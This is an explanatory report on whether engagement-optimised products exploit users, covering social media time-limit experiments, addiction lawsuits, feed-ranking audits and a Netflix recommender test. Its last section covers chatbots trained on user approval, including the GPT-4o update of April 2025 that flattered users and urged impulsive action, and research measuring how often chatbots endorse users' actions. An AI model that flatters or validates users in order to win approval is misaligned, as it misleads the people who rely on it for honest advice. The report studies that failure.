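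Access to a tool for limiting app use reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day (16%) over twelve weeks. The reduction was about 24 minutes in the first three weeks and 19 in the final week. In the last three-week period, 78% of the group still had limits low enough to constrain their use. A limit doesn't benefit people who already use an app exactly as much as they planned, so Allcott and colleagues interpret the tool's popularity as evidence of self-control problems. Participants were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

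Applied strictly to people's earlier habits, the limits would have cut use by 53 minutes a day, but they were only partly effective because participants often extended their time. The researchers reminded everyone of their recent use before asking for a forecast, yet participants with neither the bonus nor the tool still underestimated their use over the next three weeks by about 6 minutes a day.

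### How 24 minutes becomes 48

The 31% figure comes from a model that combines the two treatments. The model uses the limits to estimate the immediate effect of removing self-control problems, which was 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks. It estimates the rest from the bonus, which shows how much a change in use today affects use later.

Use fell by 56 minutes during the payments and by 19 in the three weeks after them, so each minute cut in one period removes about 19/56 = 0.34 minutes in the next. The 12 minutes in the period after that combine a knock-on from the 19 with what remained of the effect of the original 56. The numbers fit if about 30% of a habit's strength carries over from one period to the next:

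0.34 × 19 + 0.34 × 0.30 × 56 ≈ 12

When someone uses an app for one more minute every day, the effects of all the earlier periods add up to 0.34 + 0.34 × 0.30 + 0.34 × 0.30² + … = 0.34/(1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.49. Each minute of steady daily use therefore creates about half a minute of further demand, which creates more demand in turn. Removing self-control problems undoes all of this, so

long-run reduction = 24.3/(1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

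and 48 minutes is 31% of 153.

The same data give an estimate of temptation in dollars. If $2.50 an hour cuts use by 56 minutes, then $1.09 an hour would cut it proportionally, by 24.3 minutes. In the model, people choose in the moment as if an hour on these apps were worth $1.09 more than they would have judged beforehand.

### What the estimate depends on

Only the first half of the 48 minutes was observed directly in people using limits. Under the model, the effect of the limits should have grown as habits weakened, from 24 minutes in the first three weeks to about 33, 38 and 41 in the following periods. Instead it shrank a little. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and suggest that people's motivation to use the limits may have faded, or that habits respond differently to limits than to prices. Readers who doubt the habit calculation have only the measured reduction of 16%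 to rely on.

Other assumptions probably make the estimate too low. The calculation assumes that the limits removed self-control problems completely, although people kept overriding them. Most alternative versions of the model gave larger effects, as did reweighting the sample to resemble the US population more closely.

The figure may also overstate how much people would change their lives. About 12 minutes a day, more than half of the time saved by the limits, went to other apps on the same phone. Participants also reported slightly more use of the restricted services on other devices. The bonus produced no detectable switching to other phone apps, and the researchers don't know why the two treatments differed. The headline figure also includes web browsers, which aren't social media. Fewer people would probably have set limits without a survey to guide them through it. Only 5% of the sample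 used an app to restrict their phone use when the study began.

The experiment ran early in the pandemic, when 88% of participants said they were using their phones more than usual. In the 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues add that short-form video has grown enormously since then, so the kind and amount of overuse may have changed. Participants were 34 years old on average. The results were similar for those under 30, but the experiment included nobody under 18, the group at the centre of most lawsuits and new laws.

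Individuals also differ widely from the average. According to the brief, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. In the first survey, 42% of people said they used their phones the right amount.

Overuse also doesn't mean that social media makes people worse off overall. The researchers put the loss from self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks. Their simple calculation assumes that the extra time people spend because of these problems is worth between nothing and $1.09 an hour less than what they give up for it. The average loss is about 55 cents an hour, so 24 minutes a day costs about 22 cents. Across all American users, this comes to roughly $20 billion a year. The brief compares this with estimates that individual platforms provide Americans with benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300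 billion a year.

Cutting down had modest effects on how people felt. The bonus improved an index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people reported better concentration and less distraction. Neither treatment had a detectable effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression, although a few weeks may be too short for such effects to appear.

### Could heavy use be a rational choice?

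In 1988, the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed a theory of rational addiction, in which people know that using something now will make them want more of it later, and weigh this when they choose to use it. Forming a habit therefore does not, alone, show that someone has made a mistake. For example, someone who enjoys a forum more as they get to know its members has formed a habit in this sense, and may be glad they did.

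The theory is a special case of Allcott and colleagues' model, so they could test it. A person who looks ahead should start cutting down before the payments begin, because a weaker habit makes the money easier to earn. With fully rational foresight, the model predicts a reduction of about 16 minutes a day in the run-up. The researchers tested this on the second half of that period, when the actual reduction was about 2 minutes, or 12% of the prediction. They left out the first half because most of the reduction came just after the announcement, whereas foresight should have the strongest effect just before the payments start.

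When asked to forecast their use after the bonus, participants predicted its lasting effect quite accurately. So people seem to know that habits form but pay little attention to this when they pick up their phones.

A rational addict would also have no reason to give up money for a time limit, but about 58% of those with the tool were willing to do so. The other 42% were not, so rational addiction may still describe some users well.

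### People who stay because others do

Some people who can control their use of a platform still regret being on it. Bursztyn and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Allcott and colleagues, found that social media appears to benefit its users when researchers consider each person separately, but that the overall effect is negative once they also count the harm to people who aren't on the platform.

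Suppose a student's classmates arrange everything on an app. She would lose $30 by leaving it on her own, but would be $10 better off if everyone left. She would need to be paid $30 to close her account, which makes the app look valuable, yet she would vote to abolish it.

The student opens the app because it is the best choice available to her, and she would endorse that choice on reflection, so she has no psychological weakness in the sense used here. A time limit wouldn't help her, because she doesn't want to use the app less while her friends carry on. She and her friends would need to agree to cut back together. Wait Until 8th, an American campaign in which parents pledge not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, addresses the same problem by activating the pledge only when ten families in a grade have signed.

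Both kinds of user may say in surveys that they spend too much time on social media, and both contribute to engagement. One person's excess use can also make a platform harder for friends to avoid, so the friends use it more and that use becomes a habit. Allcott and colleagues' model leaves out this effect, so self-control problems could cause more use across a whole population than the model implies.

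### Did the apps' design make self-control worse?

The experiment shows that people used the apps of 2020 more than they wanted to, but not that tuning those apps for engagement was the reason, because every participant used the ordinary versions. People also have self-control problems with many things that nobody optimises. In the first survey, participants named exercise, saving for retirement and healthy eating alongside social media and smartphones as the things they most often did too much or too little.

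Experts whom Mogensen interviewed for *Scientific American* blame never-ending feeds, autoplay and engagement-based algorithms. The most direct test would be to remove one such feature for a random group of users. But a fall in viewing time wouldn't show that the extra use came from habit or poor self-control, because a feature can also raise use by making an app more enjoyable. Allcott and colleagues call a feature addictive if users would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it in the moment. They call distinguishing addictive features from enjoyable ones a key challenge and ask for more research on it.

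Their own limit tool suggests how one could do this. Researchers could randomly turn autoplay on or off and, within each group, give half the participants the tool. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Daily use without limits | Daily use with limits | Reduction from limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoplay off | 100 minutes | 90 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Autoplay on | 130 minutes | 100 minutes | 30 minutes |

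Here autoplay adds 30 minutes a day. People who can set limits keep 10 of those minutes, which suggests they want them, and use the limits to cut the other 20. An ordinary A/B test would show only the 30-minute gain. If the limits had cut use by 10 minutes both with and without autoplay, autoplay would have made the app more engaging without making self-control worse.

Researchers have made more progress with features that help people stop, such as the pop-up in *Can't Stop*, which prompted people to stop scrolling, and the limit tool, which reduced use by an average of 22 minutes. Allcott and colleagues are now using the different waiting times from the 2020 experiment to study how much friction a limit needs. They reason that if temptation passes quickly, a short wait may be enough, because people are less tempted by extra time they would get in two minutes than by extra time they can have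 now. Most built-in tools, including Apple's Screen Time, let people override a limit immediately.

Even a strong result about friction would not show whether optimisation had created the problem. The 2026 brief likens social media to gambling apps because both are always available and continuously refined through A/B testing. This makes it plausible that testing has selected features that weaken self-control. To confirm this, researchers would need to compare an app before and after many rounds of testing, or obtain the companies' records of which changes they kept and why.

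### Habit or addiction

Psychiatrists don't recognise social media addiction as a diagnosis. The psychiatrist Sally Satel (2026) notes in *Can You Really Be Addicted to Social Media* that gambling disorder is the only behavioural addiction in the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. Allcott and colleagues define addiction independently of the manual, but their definition covers much milder behaviour than most people associate with the word.

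Estimates of how many people are addicted depend heavily on the questions asked. In the 2020 experiment, 41% of participants reported that they often or always experienced at least one sign of more severe addiction, such as losing sleep because of their phone or trying and failing to use it less. Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood assessed 380 American Instagram users for symptoms of addictive use. According to The Independent, 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, but only 2% had symptoms that indicated addiction. The 2020 survey asked about phones, while Anderson and Wood asked about a single app. More importantly, the 41% includes people who reported only one sign, which falls far short of a disorder.

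Anderson and Wood believe that most people who feel addicted simply have a habit. In *Does social media use show established, neurocognitive features of addiction*, Gunschera (2026) raises a related concern about questionnaires based on the symptoms of substance addiction. Gunschera argues that judging social media use by its resemblance to drug use risks treating normal behaviour as an illness while missing what keeps harmful use going.

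Abstinence experiments give the critics some support. Michael Wadsley and Niklas Ihssen asked students to give up social media for a week. Most didn't manage to stop completely, but they cut their use from between three and four hours a day to about half an hour, according to TIME. In Nautilus' *Social Media Is Not Heroin*, Wadsley says that most people can cut their use substantially without severe effects on mood or cravings, and that excessive use may be better described as a habit. The students spent more time on video games and online shopping, much as Allcott and colleagues' participants switched to other apps.

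Other clinicians think a diagnosis may be justified. Kuntz (2026) reports in *Engineered Addiction* that heavy use could fit an existing category, "other specified disorders due to addictive behaviors", although the evidence has gaps and estimates of how common the problem is vary widely.

Whether heavy use is called an addiction or a habit matters less for the argument about engagement than it does in medicine. A habit that people would rather not have still adds to watch time without benefiting them. But the critics' findings are evidence against assuming that every heavy user is unable to stop.

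### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable in the first social media addiction case to reach trial. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified in court as KGM, said she became addicted to social media as a child and that this worsened her mental health. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), the jury decided that both companies' negligence was a substantial factor in causing her harm. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. In June the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and in July both companies appealed.

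Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for what other people post, so the plaintiff's lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay. As Satel explained before the verdict, jurors had to decide whether the plaintiff's addiction came from the content she saw or the way the platforms delivered it. Engagement-based ranking is hard to classify as either, because it is a design choice about which content to show. During the trial, Meta and YouTube repeatedly questioned whether the case intruded on their legal protection.

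After hearing five weeks of evidence, the twelve or so jurors thought the companies had failed to take reasonable care and that this had contributed substantially to one woman's harm. The punitive award suggests that they also thought the conduct deserved punishment. But a substantial factor need not be the main cause, and the jury had no randomised comparison showing how she would have fared with a different feed. The verdict also doesn't establish how common such harm is, which features caused it, or whether the companies arrived at those features by optimising for engagement.

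Mike Masnick, editor of the technology news site Techdirt, disputed the scientific basis of the case in the site's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts* (2026). He relies largely on Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University. Nesi accepts that "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people who can't stop even though their use seriously impairs their lives, but not for the vast majority of users. She also argues that using the word sparingly strengthens the case against platforms, because a claim about average users shifts attention from product design to diagnosing individuals. Her objection is compatible with the jury's decision about KGM, who may belong to that small group, but it is a stronger objection to treating the verdict as a finding about everyone.

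Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, but by early November 2026 no second Los Angeles jury had reached a verdict. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that the next two teenagers whose cases were due for trial settled or dropped their claims, and that the first school district chosen for trial settled with all the companies. Jury selection for another trial, involving two teenagers, began on 28 October. Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that Meta settled with the second teenager two days later and that Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled on 2 November. In October, a New Mexico judge imposed a $25 billion penalty on Meta for misleading statements about privacy and hate speech, not for addictive design.

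The largest settlement came in August, when Meta agreed to pay nearly every US state and territory up to $18 billion in total while denying any wrongdoing. *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes* (Kovac, 2026) describes the changes Meta must make for users under 18. They include a default limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use, restricted access between midnight and 6 a.m., and no push notifications during school hours. Meta will also hide likes by default. If Meta introduces all of these changes together, researchers could see whether teenagers use the apps less, but not which change caused the drop.

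## What engagement ranking selects, and what users say they want

Experiments with time limits suggest that people use their apps more than they would like, but don't show which posts keep people there or whether they wanted to see those posts. *Algorithm-mediated social learning in online social networks* (Brady, Lindstrom and colleagues, 2023) proposes that ranking amplifies prestigious, in-group, moral or emotional information, which it shortens to PRIME.

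People have good reasons to pay attention to such information. Copying successful people is a quick way to learn, and knowing what one's own group expects makes it easier to get along. Noticing who breaks moral rules helps a community maintain cooperation, according to an account of the theory in Scientific American. But people reliably respond to PRIME content, so a system trained on engagement will show them more of it than they would otherwise see, and the cues become misleading. People can fake prestige to get attention. Extreme views that appear often and with many likes may seem more common than they are, as Kellogg Insight notes. Readers use prestige as a proxy for success, so Goodhart's law applies to their judgement as well as to the company's metric.

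Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, adds a reason to expect this from any system that tries to predict behaviour. Fast, emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements because they are more frequent and vary less from person to person. Lerman attributes both political polarisation and poor mental health among teenagers to this mechanism, but offers no new data and acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether social media causes the mental health problems.

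Users may have chosen to follow angry accounts, or may want angry posts, and any test has to allow for both. Comparing an engagement-ranked feed with a chronological feed of followed accounts controls for which accounts users follow. Researchers have to ask users whether they want the individual posts.

### An audit of Twitter's timeline

Milli and colleagues did both in February 2023, with 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension hid the page while it collected the first ten posts the engagement ranking would have shown each person. At the same moment, the researchers fetched the ten most recent posts from the accounts that person followed. They left out advertisements.

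Participants then rated all of these posts, usually about twenty, in random order. They judged which emotions the author expressed and which they felt themselves. For political posts, they also judged how partisan the post was and whether its author expressed hostility to a political out-group (the side the author opposed, which could be the reader's own). They reported whether the post made them feel better or worse about each side. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter.

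The table gives the difference between the two timelines in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings varied within the chronological timeline.

| Rating | Engagement timeline compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anxiety expressed by the author | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed by the author | +0.22 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
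| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Out-group animosity | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings towards the out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings towards the in-group | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such posts: all posts | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such posts: political posts | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed bell curves, a difference of 0.47 SD would mean that a random post from the engagement timeline was angrier than a random chronological one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Among political posts alone, the difference in expressed anger was 0.75 SD, which raises that figure to about 70%. The researchers got similar results when they had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, label the posts, so the contrast doesn't depend only on how participants read their opponents' tone.

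The audit supports the emotional part of the PRIME hypothesis, mostly for negative emotions. The researchers expected readers to feel happier and less angry when reading the engagement timeline, because platforms test their rankings for retention and people presumably return to places that make them feel good. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious, so testing for retention evidently doesn't remove everything unpleasant from a feed.

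Overall, users said they wanted the posts in the engagement timeline slightly more than those in the chronological one, but they wanted its political posts less. Its other posts must have made up the difference, either because users liked them more or because there were more of them. Neither effect is large. By the same bell-curve conversion, users would prefer a random political post chosen for engagement to a random chronological one about 45% of the time.

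Twitter's A/B tests had found that the engagement timeline increased the time people spent on the platform. If time spent is treated as a proxy for what users say they want, the audit found no conflict between the two for the timeline as a whole. It did find one for political posts, because the ranking that kept people on the platform longer also chose political posts they wanted less.

We would expect that conflict if ranking exploited a readiness to react to provocation, but it has other possible explanations. People may dislike the political posts the ranking adds from strangers simply because they never asked to hear from those strangers. The researchers also didn't record which of the rated posts participants engaged with, so the unwanted posts may not be the ones that held their attention.

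Survey participants were quite willing to ask for posts that attacked the other side. This suggests they weren't just giving respectable answers, such as saying they didn't want angry posts when they actually enjoyed them.

### What users asked for

Milli and colleagues built a third timeline from the survey answers. They gave each post 1 point if the user wanted posts like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring posts. This stated-preference timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement timeline, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

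Almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing posts by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Suppose a Democrat's timeline of twenty posts includes three attacks on Republicans and three on Democrats, and the reader wants only the attacks on Republicans. Sorting by stated preference halves the number of hostile posts by removing only the attacks on Democrats. In the audit, the stated-preference timeline had about the same share of posts attacking the other side as the engagement timeline. The two timelines also didn't differ significantly in how they made readers feel about either side.

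The result complicates the idea that only impulsive choices are biased. Agan and colleagues had found that Facebook's engagement ranking favoured people's own racial or religious group, and that ranking by stated preference reduced this. Milli and colleagues found the reverse for politics. They suggest that preferring one's own political side may be partly deliberate. If so, that preference isn't a psychological weakness in the sense used here, even if it makes politics worse. Brady and colleagues' "in-group" category therefore seems to include both biases people would disown and loyalties they endorse.

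The stated-preference timeline was drawn from a pool of only about twenty posts, half of them selected by engagement ranking. Users might have welcomed civil posts from the other side if the pool had included more. When the researchers broke ties against hostile posts instead of at random, hostility fell sharply without any increase in posts from the user's own side.

The sample was younger than Twitter's users in a 2020 national survey (53% were under 35, compared with 33%) and more Democratic (56% compared with 43%). A snapshot also misses how ranking changes what creators write and whom users follow. These changes would make the chronological timeline more like the engagement one, so the comparison may understate the total effect of ranking.

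### How X's algorithm has changed since

X has since replaced the system that Milli and colleagues audited. Twitter published its ranking weights in March 2023, a month after the audit. The Center for Social Media and Politics at New York University reported that a predicted reply then counted as much as 27 reposts or 54 likes. In the August 2026 code, a reply is worth 10 likes, or 40 when the reader and author follow each other.

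X has also changed the models that make the predictions. According to Social Media Today, Musk says the feed has been "purely AI" driven since November 2025. PPC Land reports that X's January 2026 release replaced nearly all hand-written rules with a model based on Grok, the company's AI system.

Mick found another feature in the December code, which X has built but not switched on. It would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if people repost it unusually often for the number of likes it gets (the threshold is 7%), or click on its links much more than they normally would. X calls this signal "negativity", so it evidently suspects that some kinds of engagement indicate hostile content.

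If provocative posts did well in 2023 mainly because people replied to them, the lower reply weight should have weakened the effect. But the score multiplies each weight by a prediction, and a better model may predict angry replies more accurately. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* doubts that releasing part of the code makes X's ranking clear, because Grok's role in it remains uncertain. The weights alone are not enough to tell whether a repeat of the audit would find more anger or less. The 2023 figures are evidence of what engagement ranking can select, but they do not measure X today.

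### Turning the ranking off on Facebook and Instagram

An audit can't show what a different feed would do to people over several weeks. During the 2020 American election campaign, academics working with Meta switched some consenting users to a chronological feed and left others on the normal one. The study covered about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

People on the chronological feed spent about 21% less time on the platforms than those on the normal feed, based on figures in the research team's summary, the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). Compared with the average American user, the normal-feed group spent 73% more time each day and the chronological group 37% more.

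The effect on content was mixed:

| Type of content | Facebook: share of feed | Change when chronological | Instagram: share of feed | Change when chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

The fall in uncivil posts on Facebook fits the PRIME hypothesis. The rise in untrustworthy content seems to count against it, but Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* gives a simpler explanation. Meta's normal ranking pushes down sources that repeatedly share misinformation, and the chronological feed removed that protection along with the engagement ranking. The experiment compared a chronological feed with Meta's whole ranking system, so it can't isolate the effect of optimising for engagement.

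After three months, the chronological feed had made no significant difference to polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes. Two related Facebook experiments had similar results. When researchers removed reshared posts, people saw less than half as much political news and 30.6% less content from untrustworthy sources. They also knew less about the news, but were no less polarised. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that reducing posts from politically like-minded sources by a third also reduced uncivil content, but had no measurable effect on attitudes.

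These results are strong evidence that changing a person's feed for three months has little effect on their politics, but weaker evidence about what ranking has done over many years. The project's leaders suggest that the period may have been too short, that the platforms had already existed for a long time, or that people also get their politics from elsewhere. Participants' friends also stayed on the normal feed, and the people writing posts had the same incentives as before.

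Attitudes also don't show whether a feed exploits anyone, because someone can lose an hour a day to a feed and keep the same opinions. The Meta experiment shows that ranking increases use, but the published summary doesn't report whether users wanted the extra time.

### Turning the ranking on at X

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American X users to stay on either the For You feed or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. They assigned the feeds at random, without X's cooperation, and 4,965 people completed the study. About three quarters had been using the For You feed beforehand and a quarter had chosen the chronological one, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

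Some participants also installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed:

| | Chronological | For You |
|---|---|---|
| Median likes per post | 40 | 933 |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Posts from news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |

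The algorithm especially favoured activists on the user's own side, as the in-group part of Brady and colleagues' hypothesis predicts. But the hypothesis doesn't explain why the algorithm also showed Democrats more conservative content, which rose from 5.4% to 9.3% of the political posts they saw. The largest change in the table, the drop in posts from news outlets, could reflect weak engagement with news or a decision by X. The researchers say that such effects may depend on the preferences of a platform's owner.

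Switching on X's algorithm raised an index of engagement by 0.14 SD and had no significant effect on wellbeing. We would expect this if the extra use was worth about as much to people as whatever it replaced, but the increase in use was small and seven weeks may be too short to affect life satisfaction.

Unlike the Meta experiment, this one found changes in political opinion. Participants who switched to the algorithm were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republicans' policy priorities, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Republicans and independents seemed to account for most of the shift. Party loyalty and hostility to the other party didn't change.

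Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that people followed more conservative activists while it was on, and those accounts stayed in their feeds afterwards. At the end of the study, a chronological feed would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts for participants the experiment had moved to the algorithm than for those who had stayed chronological. This may help explain why turning off Meta's ranking did so little. But people who choose a chronological feed may differ in other ways, such as wanting more control, and the researchers can't rule out that this contributed to the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

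The finding also makes chronological feeds a weaker baseline. Researchers use them to represent what users chose for themselves, but the ranking had influenced some of those choices. This problem also affects Milli and colleagues' comparison.

The change in opinion alone is not evidence of exploitation, because people also change their minds when they find an argument convincing, and many of those who followed a new activist were presumably glad to have found one. Showing exploitation would require evidence that they rejected the choice on reflection, which the experiment didn't test for.

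### The dispute over YouTube

A similar problem affects the claim that YouTube's recommendations lead viewers down a "rabbit hole" to extreme videos. In the studies that Milli and colleagues cite, many viewers reached extreme channels through subscriptions or outside links, so they were presumably looking for them. But they could have subscribed after YouTube had recommended the channel months before, just as recommendations on X led users to follow new accounts.

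*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports three experiments, one on gun policy and two on the minimum wage, that varied how slanted or balanced the recommendations were. The slanted recommendations had limited effects on polarisation. This is evidence against the idea that brief exposure to one-sided recommendations is enough to radicalise people, but it can't rule out slower effects, or larger ones among the few viewers who already seek out extreme videos.

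### Better recommendations at Netflix

The strongest evidence that better prediction may help users comes from outside social media. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment on more than 8.5 million Netflix subscribers between February and April 2025. For 60 days, Netflix froze the recommendation system for one group and kept improving it for the other.

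The improvements increased total viewing and the share of it that began with a recommendation. Recommendations and viewing both shifted from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles, with little change for the most obscure ones.

Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which the system recommends a hit whenever it can't predict what someone would like best. Suppose 60 of 100 subscribers would most enjoy the current hit, 30 a moderately popular drama and 10 an obscure documentary. An older system identifies 15 of the 30 who would prefer the drama and shows the other 15 the hit. A better system identifies 24. If a third of the people shown the wrong title watch nothing, the better system produces three more viewings. Viewing rises because three more people find something they like, without the system exploiting a lapse of self-control.

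This account predicts the shift towards moderately popular titles, so the shift deserves more weight than the rise in viewing alone. But Aridor and colleagues' model relies on revealed preference, assuming that people watch a recommended title only when they prefer it to doing something else. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a more moreish catalogue would also increase viewing, and moderately popular series could be the hardest to stop watching. Even in Aridor and colleagues' model, average match quality can fall as total viewing rises, because better recommendations also draw in people who like the title only a little.

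All six researchers worked for Netflix during the project. The company had an obvious interest in the result, though few outsiders could have run a test of this size. Netflix subscribers also pay for access and choose a film or series, so the finding may not apply to a free feed of short posts.

### What each design can test

| Design | What it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Asking users to rate posts from two feeds | Whether ranking selects posts that users say they don't want | Whether those posts produce the extra engagement |
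| Moving users to a different feed | Whether ranking increases use or changes opinions | Whether users want the extra use, and how ranking affects creators |
| Tracing how viewers reached a video | Whether a recommendation led directly to it | Whether earlier recommendations shaped their subscriptions |
| Freezing an older recommender | Whether better prediction increases viewing | Whether viewers benefit |

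The audit of Twitter supports the modest claim that engagement and stated preference sometimes diverge. It also gives some support to the stronger claim that optimising for engagement favours exploiting weaknesses, because the divergence appeared where posts were angriest. A better test would randomly assign people to feeds and later ask whether they were glad to have seen the posts they replied to or lingered on. Exploitation would be the natural explanation if most of the extra replies under engagement ranking were to posts that people wished they hadn't seen, but the extra replies would count in the ranking's favour if people were glad to have seen those posts.

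None of these studies can test the claim that every behavioural metric must fail if a company optimises it hard enough, because each examines only one or two versions of a system. Netflix's study comes closest, since it compares a weaker recommender with a stronger one, a kind of test the company runs periodically. If Netflix also asked both groups the next day whether what they had watched was worth their time, it could see whether satisfaction keeps rising with viewing or starts to fall.

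## Chatbots trained on user approval

Feeds are trained mostly on what people do, but the companies that train chatbots also ask people what they think of the replies. A thumbs-up is a voluntary statement of preference, so it should avoid some of the problems of watch time, which increases even when someone can't stop scrolling. But approval is also an imperfect measure of whether a reply helps, because people tend to like replies that agree with them or comfort them even when those replies don't help. Williams and colleagues used simulated users to show what training on approval can do. The evidence on real users comes from both deployed chatbots and experiments.

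### How approval enters training

A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of writing. Developers then train it to reply well, which is called post-training. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes this stage for ChatGPT. OpenAI trains the model on examples of ideal replies and then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

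Approval can enter this process in several ways:

- Rater comparisons: people compare replies to the same prompt, and developers train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which reply people would prefer. The preference model can then score new replies during training.
- Product feedback: the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give become a reward signal.
- A/B tests: before deciding whether to release a new model, the company looks at a small number of users' ratings, their choices between pairs of replies, and their usage patterns.

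OpenAI combines many reward signals, including whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The balance between them matters a great deal. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about investing their savings in a weak business idea, and the company adds predicted approval to its main reward (the scores in this example are invented).

| Reply | Main reward | Predicted approval | Total with 20% weight on approval | Total with 40% weight on approval |
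|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Training favours the frank reply until approval makes up a third of the total. Above that, it favours the flattering one.

A rating can mislead even when the person gives it calmly and sincerely, because they usually give it before they know how the advice turned out. Someone who is told that their partner was to blame for an argument may rate the reply highly and regret the rating only after sending an angry message. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, that rating may come from system 2. A time limit wouldn't help this person, because their problem is a lack of information rather than impulsiveness.

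### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

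OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, said that the update had put too much weight on short-term feedback. A second explanation, on 2 May, gave more detail. OpenAI had combined changes to its use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory of past conversations and the freshness of its data. Each had looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This resembles the pattern in the table above.

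This was an early assessment, and the account includes no test of the update without the thumbs signal, so it doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from that signal. OpenAI also says the signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Before OpenAI released the update, its automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and the A/B test than to the testers' impressions, and released the update.

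The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because it relied partly on the same ratings as the training. If a model earns more thumbs-ups by flattering people, a test that counts thumbs-ups will show an improvement. OpenAI needed a measure that flattery wouldn't inflate, and the expert testers' impressions were the closest it had.

Afterwards, OpenAI said that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early. In its first account, OpenAI had promised to revise how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily. That would help more when users later find out that they received bad advice than when they never do.

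This is the clearest public case of approval misleading the developer of a major chatbot, because OpenAI itself named the signal it had added. The failure was also unusually easy to notice. OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and the problem was plain within two days. A slower drift towards agreement might not have stood out.

### How often deployed chatbots flatter and cling

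In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 chatbot models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They were studying what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, views or self-image. Earlier research had mostly tested whether models agree with false statements, such as that Nice is the capital of France. But a chatbot can also flatter users while contradicting them, for example by replying "You did what's right for you" to someone who fears they did wrong.

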